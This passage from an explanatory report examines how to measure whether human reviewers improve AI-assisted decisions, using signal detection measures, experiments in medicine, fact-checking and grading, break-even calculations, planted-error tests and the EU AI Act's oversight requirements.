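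In the contingent criterion model, if the aid fails at random, the ideal user described earlier has an advice-level d′ of 1.5 and an advice-level c of −1.11 across all advice. These values equal the user's d′ for cases and their case criterion after a yes. A larger shift in the case criteria makes the advice-level c more negative but leaves the advice-level d′ unchanged. The shift therefore raises this user's team discrimination without making them better at detecting wrong advice.

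Benk and Miller distinguish judging a case from judging the advice about it, but the criterion they report, c, describes only how people judged the cases, not how readily they accepted the advice. They cite Langer and colleagues to argue that effective oversight requires a stable criterion. But a shift in people's criterion for judging cases when they receive informative advice does not show that they became worse at catching the AI's errors.

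### Acceptance rates, accuracy and explanations

Many experiments report either how often people accept an AI's advice or how accurate their final decisions are, but not both. Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2024), in *AI Reliance and Decision Quality*, show why neither measure is enough alone. They divide decisions into four groups according to whether the advice was right and whether the person followed it. Final accuracy is the share of cases in which people followed correct advice plus the share in which they overrode wrong advice.

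In their example, an AI is right in 7 of 10 cases and a person follows its advice in 7. The acceptance rate is 70% whichever seven recommendations the person follows, but the accuracy of the final answers varies. If the person follows the seven correct recommendations, every final answer is correct. If the person follows all three wrong recommendations and four correct ones, only four answers are correct. Choosing seven at random would give 58% accuracy on average.

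Accuracy can be just as misleading. With the same AI, someone who cannot tell good advice from bad is right 50% of the time if they accept half of the advice and 66% if they accept 90% of it. If an explanation led this person to increase their acceptance rate from 50% to 90%, their accuracy would rise by 16 percentage points, but their advice-level d′ would still be 0.

Researchers often hope that explanations will help people recognise an AI's mistakes. Schoeffer and colleagues cite a 2022 meta-study by Schemmer and colleagues, which found that explanations did not significantly improve accuracy in most experiments. They also cite several experiments in which explanations changed how much advice people accepted, regardless of whether it was correct. In signal detection terms, those explanations changed the criterion, c, more clearly than sensitivity, d′.

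Berger and colleagues examined another 50,390 decisions from 16 conditions that they classed as explained advice. Compared with ordinary advice, explained advice did not consistently raise or lower d′ or c. In the study of dermatologists, adding explanations to the AI's diagnosis did not improve accuracy further.

Their comparison of explanations with the tie-breaking procedure is less informative than it seems. Tie-breaking was more accurate in 11 of the 16 conditions, but in three of these, people saw highlighted words or example reviews without the AI's answer, so they had no recommendation to accept or reject. In the other 13 conditions, tie-breaking did better in eight, though in four of those the evidence barely favored a meaningful difference. It did worse in three, all with fake hotel reviews. It did worst, by 6 points, when people saw the AI's answer and the AI's stated accuracy.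 That information could have helped simply by persuading people to accept more advice from an AI that was far more accurate than they were.

### Errors that overseers let stand

*Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics* (Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues, 2026) tested whether physicians notice when an AI is failing. With the AI's advice, 48 physicians and final-year medical students classified 40 heart sounds as normal or abnormal. They were told that the AI had been 96% accurate in earlier tests. In the experiment, it was right on 90% of the first ten sounds, 60% of the second ten, 50% of the third ten and none of the last ten.

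Participants' accuracy fell from 81% in the first block to 58% in the last. All the recommendations in the last block were wrong, so participants overrode 58% of them and accepted 42%. If they accepted wrong advice equally often in the first block, they must have accepted about 84% of the correct advice. These rates give an advice-level d′ of about 1.2, so participants had some ability to recognise wrong advice. The estimate is rough because the sounds and their visual displays no longer matched in the last block, which may have changed how people treated the advice.

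Half of the participants had to classify each sound before they saw the AI's answer. They were right on only 52% of the sounds in the last block, compared with 65% for those who saw the advice first, although Schlicker and colleagues had expected answering first to help people resist wrong advice. Participants' unaided accuracy did not decline significantly as the AI got worse, but their confidence in their own answers did. Forming an independent judgment gives people little protection if they then trust it less than the AI's.

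Only six of the 48 participants mentioned the AI's decline without prompting, and 18 did when asked directly. People can therefore override many wrong outputs without realising that the system is failing. For this reason, Gaube and colleagues propose separate layers of oversight, in which some people correct individual outputs and others monitor the system's performance over many cases.

The direction of an error can also affect whether people correct it. In *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026) showed each of 1,339 Greek teachers one piece of student work with a score of 5 out of 10. The score was always wrong, because the work deserved either 8 or 2. Some teachers read that a colleague had given the score, and others read that an AI had. The teachers could see which answers were correct before giving their own score.

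When the original score was too harsh, teachers' own scores were off by an average of 1.39 points if it was labelled as a colleague's and 1.59 if it was labelled as the AI's. After adjustment for other differences between the teachers, the error was 0.30 points (22%) larger with the AI label. When the original score was too lenient, the label made no significant difference. Teachers who corrected less of the AI's harsh error tended to rate the AI as more competent and responsible, but they gave these ratings after grading, so they may partly have been justifying a decision they had already made.

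Goulas and colleagues included no correct scores, so their experiment measures how strongly teachers corrected errors but not how often they would have changed a correct score. The teachers may have been worse at recognising harsh errors by an AI, or they may have required more evidence before overruling it. Researchers could tell these explanations apart by adding student work that deserved exactly 5.

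## Measuring whether a human reviewer adds value

In a 2024 fact-checking experiment by Agarwal and colleagues, people judged whether statements were true. They were right 68.9% of the time alone and 72.3% of the time when they saw an AI's probability for each statement. The AI alone was right 73.3% of the time, so adding a human reviewer did not improve on its accuracy.

### Three baselines

The same results can therefore give three different scores:

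gain over the person = team accuracy − person's accuracy

gain over the AI = team accuracy − AI's accuracy

share of the possible gain = (team accuracy − better party's accuracy) / (ceiling − better party's accuracy)

A hospital deciding whether to give its radiologists an AI needs the first score. A hospital that already has the AI and is deciding whether radiologists should review its answers needs the second. The third score compares the team with the optimal combination of human and AI. It is 0 for a team that only matches its better member and 1 for a team that matches the optimal combination. All three scores can use d′ instead of accuracy.

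In the fact-checking experiment, the team's accuracy was 3.4 percentage points higher than the person's alone and 1.0 point lower than the AI's alone. Agarwal and colleagues estimated the ceiling at 75.3% with a statistical model that combined the AI's probabilities with people's answers, so the team's share of the possible gain was about −0.5. When the possible gain is small, small differences in accuracy change this share a lot. In an earlier stage of the experiment, people with the same kind of advice were right 73.5% of the time, which would make the share 0.1.

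A 2024 meta-analysis by Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, covering 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023, also found that the result depends on the baseline. People with AI did better on average than people alone, but 0.23 standard deviations worse (plausible range 0.07 to 0.39) than the person or the AI alone, whichever was better. Teams tended to gain when the person was better than the AI and to lose when the AI was better. The losses were in decision tasks, and teams did significantly better on tasks that involved creating content.

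Later results mostly follow this pattern. The first row of the table uses the pooled rates from *Beyond AI advice*, and the last two rows come from the ChatBench experiment described earlier.

| | Person alone | Team | AI alone | Gain over person | Gain over AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten pooled datasets | 69% | 73.5% | 77% | 4.5 | −3.5 |
| Fact-checking with GPT-4o | 68.9% | 72.3% | 73.3% | 3.4 | −1.0 |
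| ChatBench with GPT-4o | 61% | 85.1% | 88.4% | 24 | −3.3 |
| ChatBench with Llama | 61% | 79.5% | 78.7% | 18 | 0.8 |

The only team that did better than its AI used the weaker of the two ChatBench models, and its lead over the AI was not significant. As AI systems improve, they will outperform people on more tasks, so reviewers will more often work under the conditions where teams have tended to do worse than the AI alone.

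Small studies can make a human-AI team look slightly worse than it is relative to its better member, because the better member's score is partly luck. Suppose a person and an AI both have a true accuracy of 75%, and a study measures each on a separate set of 200 cases. The higher of the two scores will be about 1.7 percentage points too high on average. Choosing the baseline before seeing the results avoids this bias.

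### Errors fixed and correct answers broken

To find out why a team does better or worse than its AI, researchers can count the answers the reviewer changed. The final answer is right either because the AI was right and the reviewer left its answer alone, or because the AI was wrong and the reviewer corrected it. So

team accuracy = AI's accuracy + errors fixed − correct answers broken

where each term is a share of all cases. Cases in which the reviewer accepts the AI's answer have no effect on the difference between the team and the AI.

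In the ten pooled datasets, people's own answers conflicted with a wrong answer from the AI in 13% of all cases. They kept their own answer in 80% of these, correcting the AI's errors in about 10% of all cases. Their answers conflicted with a correct answer from the AI in 21% of all cases, and they kept their own in 66% of these, introducing errors in about 14% of all cases. Human review therefore lowered accuracy from the AI's 77% to 73.5%.

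People also had little chance of correcting the further 10% of cases in which they and the AI were both wrong.

By the same calculation, the tie-breaking procedure described earlier corrected a wrong AI answer in about 6% of all cases and replaced a right one with a wrong one in about 6%, so it was about as accurate as the AI alone.

### When an override pays

When there are only two possible answers, overriding the AI is right exactly when the AI is wrong. An override therefore improves expected accuracy only if the AI is more likely to be wrong than right, given everything the reviewer knows about the case. In the pooled datasets, only 43% of overrides were correct. (With more than two answers, the reviewer's answer must be more likely to be right than the AI's.)

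Over many cases, a reviewer improves on the AI if

share of errors caught / share of correct answers broken > AI's accuracy / AI's error rate

The standard a reviewer must meet rises steeply as the AI improves, because there are fewer errors to catch and more correct answers to wrongly overturn. The table is for a reviewer who catches half of the AI's errors, and its last column gives the advice-level d′ this reviewer needs to break even.

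| AI's accuracy | Largest share of correct answers the reviewer can break | Advice-level d′ needed |
|---|---|---|
| 77% | 14.9% | 1.04 |
| 90% | 5.6% | 1.59 |
| 95% | 2.6% | 1.94 |
| 99% | 0.5% | 2.57 |

A reviewer with a lower d′ could still help a little by overriding only the most obvious errors, but would then catch far fewer than half of the AI's errors.

If misses and false alarms differ in cost, the break-even point depends on which answer the AI gave. The reviewer should change a no to a yes if

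chance of a signal > cost of a false alarm / (cost of a false alarm + cost of a miss)

If a miss is nine times as bad as a false alarm, the reviewer should overrule a no when it has more than a 10% chance of being wrong, but overrule a yes only when it has more than a 90% chance of being wrong. Suppose the reviewer changes 30 of the AI's noes to yes, and 6 of these changes are right. Accuracy falls, because the changes remove 6 misses but add 24 false alarms. But the 6 misses were as bad as 54 false alarms, so the review was worthwhile.

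In the mammography study described at the start, for example, radiologists working with the AI found 34 more of the 379 cancers than the AI did alone, and gave about 42 more false alarms on the 379 healthy examinations. They were slightly less accurate than the AI, but their review was worthwhile if missing a cancer is more than about 1.2 times as bad as a false alarm. If only 1% of the women had cancer, the same rates would produce about 120 extra false alarms for every extra cancer found. Radiologists would probably demand more evidence when cancer is that rare, so the actual number of extra false alarms per extra cancer found might be lower.

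### Wrong reliance and poor discrimination

A reviewer can lose accuracy by following the AI too often or too rarely, or by following it in the wrong cases. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) shows how to separate these two losses. It defines reliance as the share of disagreements in which the person adopts the AI's answer, and compares real people with two imaginary reviewers.

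One is an ideal reviewer, who uses all the available information to choose between the person's answer and the AI's in each case. The other is equally well informed but must adopt the AI's answer exactly as often as the real people did. This constrained reviewer adopts it in the cases where the AI has the greatest advantage. The losses are

reliance loss = (ideal score − constrained score) / (ideal score − better party's score)

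discrimination loss = (constrained score − people's score) / (ideal score − better party's score)

For example, suppose an ideal reviewer in the ten pooled datasets could separate correct from incorrect opposing advice with a d′ of 1.0. This reviewer would adopt the AI's answer in about 70% of disagreements and reach an accuracy of 80.2%. The people in the datasets adopted it in 29% and reached 73.5%. A reviewer with a d′ of 1.0 who was constrained to adopt it in 29% would reach 76.0%. The people therefore lost 4.2 points by relying on the AI too little and another 2.5 by choosing the wrong cases. Guo and colleagues' scale divides these losses by the ideal reviewer's advantage over the AI, which is 3.2 points here, giving 1.3 and 0.8.

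Reliance loss resembles a badly placed criterion (c), and discrimination loss resembles a low d′. But the two methods may not divide a loss in exactly the same way, because the constrained reviewer matches people's overall reliance rather than their c.

Guo and colleagues reanalysed three experiments. In one, by Bansal and colleagues, people answered law school admission questions with an AI that was about as accurate as they were. The teams did better than either the people or the AI alone, but explanations did not improve their performance. Bansal and colleagues suspected that the explanations had made people rely on the AI too much. People did rely on it more than the ideal reviewer would have, but this lowered their performance very little. Poor choices about when to follow the AI lowered it far more, so reducing their overall trust would hardly have helped.

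In another experiment, by Lai and Tan, people tried to spot fake hotel reviews with help from an AI that was much better at it than they were. Even an ideal reviewer would barely have improved on the AI, so a human-AI team had little chance of beating it. Researchers can check for this problem before they recruit anyone by estimating the ideal reviewer's performance from a small pilot.

The method depends heavily on how researchers estimate the ideal score. When every case is unique, the data cannot show how often the AI is right on cases like it. In their main analysis, Guo and colleagues effectively gave the ideal reviewer the right answers, which exaggerates how much people could have gained. They reached the same conclusions with a more cautious estimate that groups similar cases.

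### Reviewing only the uncertain cases

The fact-checking experiment tested whether people add more value when they review fewer cases. In July 2024, 1,501 people each judged 30 statements based on Wikipedia while seeing the AI's probability for each. Agarwal and colleagues used the results to design several ways of dividing the work, then tested them in September with new participants, who judged 40 statements each. Participants earned 35 cents for each correct answer. They could search the web, but the AI, GPT-4o, could not.

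| Who decides | Accuracy | Gain over AI alone |
|---|---|---|
| People without AI advice | 68.9% | −4.4 |
| People who see the AI's probability | 72.3% | −1.0 |
| People who see one of three levels of probability | 72.5% | −0.8 |
| AI alone | 73.3% | 0 |
| AI if confident, otherwise people without advice | 74.7% | 1.4 |
| AI if confident, otherwise people who see its probability | 74.9% | 1.6 |

In the last arrangement, people judged only the statements that the AI gave between a 33% and a 69% chance of being true. The gain of 1.6 points over the AI was statistically significant (p < 0.001). People therefore had useful information, but when they reviewed every statement, they introduced more errors than they corrected.

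In the first stage, people added useful information when the AI was unsure. When it gave a statement a 50% chance of being true, people were right 62% of the time, while following the AI would have been right half the time. Limiting people's role also saved time. Participants spent an average of 45 seconds per statement when they reviewed everything, but only 20 seconds in the final arrangement, counting the statements the AI decided alone.

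When the AI was confident, people did worse than it did because they gave too much weight to their own judgment. Statements they reported as definitely false were true 29% of the time. Agarwal and colleagues estimate that correcting this overconfidence would have raised accuracy by 1.7 points, while directly correcting people's underuse of the AI's information would have added only 0.1. In an earlier study by Agarwal and other colleagues, professional radiologists instead judged their own evidence well but gave too little weight to the AI's. Training that works for one group may therefore not work for another.

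People also spent about 40% less time on a statement when the AI was confident it was true than when the AI was unsure. This made their own evidence only slightly less accurate.

Agarwal and colleagues then estimated accuracy with GPT-5.6 Sol and web access, using the 2024 participants' responses to each probability. The model alone was right on 86.4% of statements. If people reviewed all its answers, accuracy would fall to 83.0%. If they judged only the 13.9% of statements where they were expected to do better than the model, it would rise to 86.7%. The estimate assumes that people would respond to a given probability from the new model as they did to the same probability from GPT-4o.

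### The groups and the order of advice

To test whether a human reviewer adds value, researchers need the same cases judged by people alone, by the AI alone, and by people with the AI. The AI-alone results take almost no extra work, because researchers only have to record the AI's answers. Researchers should assign cases to people at random so that the aided group does not get easier ones. If reviewers are expensive, they should also test having reviewers see only the cases the AI is uncertain about.

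Researchers must also decide whether reviewers answer before they see the advice. Guo and colleagues' method assumes that they do, because this shows directly which answers people changed. But answering first may affect how people use the advice. Guo and colleagues' third reanalysis was of an experiment by Fogliato and colleagues, in which people predicted whether defendants would be rearrested. Some saw the AI's prediction immediately, while others answered first and could revise their answer after seeing it. Accuracy did not clearly differ between the groups. Guo and colleagues argue that those who answered first did better relative to what was possible, because the group that saw the prediction immediately had a slightly higher baseline.

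In the heart sound experiment described earlier, by contrast, people who answered before seeing the AI's advice did worse once the AI had failed completely. Because the evidence is mixed, a test should use the same order as the workplace. If reviewers there see the advice first, the unaided group can show what they would have answered without it.

The answer key needs checking too. Agarwal and colleagues examined 20 cases in which GPT-5.6 Sol disagreed with the key and found the key wrong or ambiguous in 12. When the key is wrong, a test can credit a reviewer for changing an answer that was right. The problem gets worse as the AI improves, because mistakes in the key make up a growing share of the AI's apparent errors.

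### How many cases a test needs

A good AI makes few errors, so a test measures how often reviewers catch wrong answers much less precisely than how often they make correct answers wrong. If a reviewer catches 10 of 20 errors, the estimated catch rate is 50%, with a margin of error of about 22 percentage points either way.

| Errors in the test | Plausible range for a 50% catch rate | Cases needed if the AI is right 95% of the time |
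|---|---|---|
| 20 | 28% to 72% | 400 |
| 100 | 40% to 60% | 2,000 |
| 400 | 45% to 55% | 8,000 |

This uncertainty also affects d′. If the reviewer who saw 20 AI errors also changes 5% of correct answers to wrong ones, their estimated advice-level d′ is 1.64, but the true value could plausibly be from about 1.1 to 2.2.

The net effect of review can be even harder to establish. Suppose an AI is right 95% of the time, and in 1,000 cases a reviewer fixes 25 errors and breaks 15 correct answers. Accuracy rises by 1 point, but the margin of error is about 1.2 points, so the review could have had no effect or done slight harm. The test would need about 3,100 cases to have an 80% chance of detecting a real gain of this size.

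Adding reviewers does not fully make up for having few AI errors to test. If 50 people each judge the same 20 errors, the test yields 1,000 judgments but still covers only 20 examples of how the AI fails. When calculating uncertainty, Agarwal and colleagues accounted for repeated judgments by the same participant and of the same statement.

### Planted errors

Researchers can get more errors to test reviewers on by planting them among the AI's real answers, as airports insert fictional threats into images of real bags. But this makes the AI seem wrong more often, so reviewers should need less evidence to override it.

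Suppose a reviewer has an advice-level d′ of 2.0 and always uses the criterion that gives the highest accuracy. In a test where 20% of the AI's answers are wrong, they would catch 62% of the errors and wrongly overrule 4.5% of the correct answers. In a job where 2% are wrong, they would catch only 17% of the errors and wrongly overrule 0.2% of the correct answers. Their discrimination is the same in both, but the test would greatly overstate the share of errors they would catch on the job.

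The net gain would mislead too, but correcting it is possible if the reviewer's criterion is known:

net gain = error rate × share of errors caught − (1 − error rate) × share of correct answers broken

In the test, this reviewer raises accuracy by 8.8 percentage points. On the job, they would lower accuracy by 3.2 points if they kept the same criterion, and raise it by 0.2 points if they adjusted the criterion ideally. People usually adjust their criterion too little, so the true effect on the job may well lie between −3.2 and +0.2 points.

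A test with many planted errors can measure discrimination, but researchers need to measure the criterion during ordinary work. They could plant a few errors over a long period and count how often reviewers override correct answers. The planted errors should be real mistakes that the same AI made on earlier cases, since invented ones may be easier or harder to notice. Someone must also ensure that an error planted in live work cannot harm anyone if the reviewer accepts it.

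### What European law requires

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. This oversight is meant to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. Overseers should be able to understand the system's abilities and limits, stay aware of automation bias, override the system's output and stop it.

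These rules do not apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), dated 8 July, amended the Act to delay them. According to the European Parliament's timeline *AI Act* (2025), last updated in October 2026, the high-risk rules will apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in Annex III, which include hiring and credit scoring. The rules will apply from 2 August 2028 to AI built into products that other EU safety laws already regulate. The law firm Steptoe's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force* confirms that the delay covers the part of the Act containing Article 14.

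One reason for the delay is that the technical standards are late. Companies that follow the official standards can presume that they comply with the matching requirements. The standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025, and by October 2026 only one standard for high-risk systems had appeared, on quality management.

*How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (Langer, Lazar and Baum, 2025) describes two ways to check compliance. An auditor could use a checklist to confirm, for example, that overseers have been trained and told about automation bias, and that there is a stop button. Or researchers could have overseers monitor the system for a set time and measure whether they detect and correct bad outputs.

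A checklist is cheap, but an overseer with an advice-level d′ of 0 could satisfy every item on it. Testing gives direct evidence but takes expertise and money, and the results may not apply to another workplace or the next version of the AI. Langer and colleagues suggest combining the two, for instance by requiring a test when a checklist gives unclear results. They also warn that without concrete standards, almost any form of oversight could count as compliant.

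Any such standard would have to specify a baseline. Gaube and colleagues distinguish three increasingly demanding goals for oversight, and each requires a different measurement. If people only have to take over when the AI fails, the test should measure how well they perform when it fails. If they have to detect errors, it should measure their advice-level d′ and c. If the team has to outperform both the person and the AI, the test should include all three groups described above.

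The wording of Article 14 that Langer and colleagues quote does not require a particular catch rate, or require the team to be more accurate than the AI. It concerns risk, so it matters how much harm different errors cause. A reviewer who prevents the most harmful errors could serve the law's purpose even if overall accuracy falls, and higher accuracy may not be enough if the reviewer misses those errors.

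### Accountability and rare failures

Some reasons for keeping a human reviewer have little to do with average accuracy. *Beyond AI advice* points out that a human expert can be legally and ethically accountable for a decision, unlike an algorithm. A person affected by the decision may also want someone who can explain it and change it.

But having a reviewer does not guarantee accountability. *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), a report from the European Union's data protection supervisor (EDPS), describes an algorithm that Polish employment offices used between 2014 and 2019 to decide how much help jobseekers received. Advisers could officially override it, but they had heavy workloads and little guidance, and some local managers discouraged or banned overrides. Gaube and colleagues warn that overseers in such positions can be blamed for failures they had no real power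 to prevent.

A laboratory test would miss this problem because participants can override the AI freely. An organisation can look for it by checking its own records for how much time reviewers have for each case, how often they override the AI, and what happens to them when they do.

Reviewers don't necessarily protect people's rights either. The EDPS describes a study in which 1,400 professionals made hiring or lending decisions, some with recommendations from a fair AI and others from a biased one. The professionals were no more likely to follow the fair AI's recommendations than the biased one's, and they tended to put their company's interests ahead of fairness.

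The case for review is stronger where an AI can occasionally fail disastrously. Suppose this happens once in 10,000 cases and does as much harm as 1,000 ordinary errors. A reviewer who adds 100 ordinary errors over those cases but has an even chance of stopping the disaster prevents, on average, five times as much harm as they cause. A test with 1,000 cases would probably show only the errors the reviewer adds, because it would have a 90% chance of including no disaster.

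Organisations therefore need to rehearse severe failures separately, as pilots do in simulators. This takes many rehearsals, because a reviewer who stops 20 out of 20 simulated disasters could still miss up to about 14% of such failures. Real failures may also be harder to stop, because they come without warning after the AI has worked well for a long time. And a reviewer can prevent harm only if the AI's output has no effect until they have checked it. In an example from the EDPS, a system picks out people for arrest and search, and an innocent person may already have suffered harm by the time someone reviews the case and releases them.
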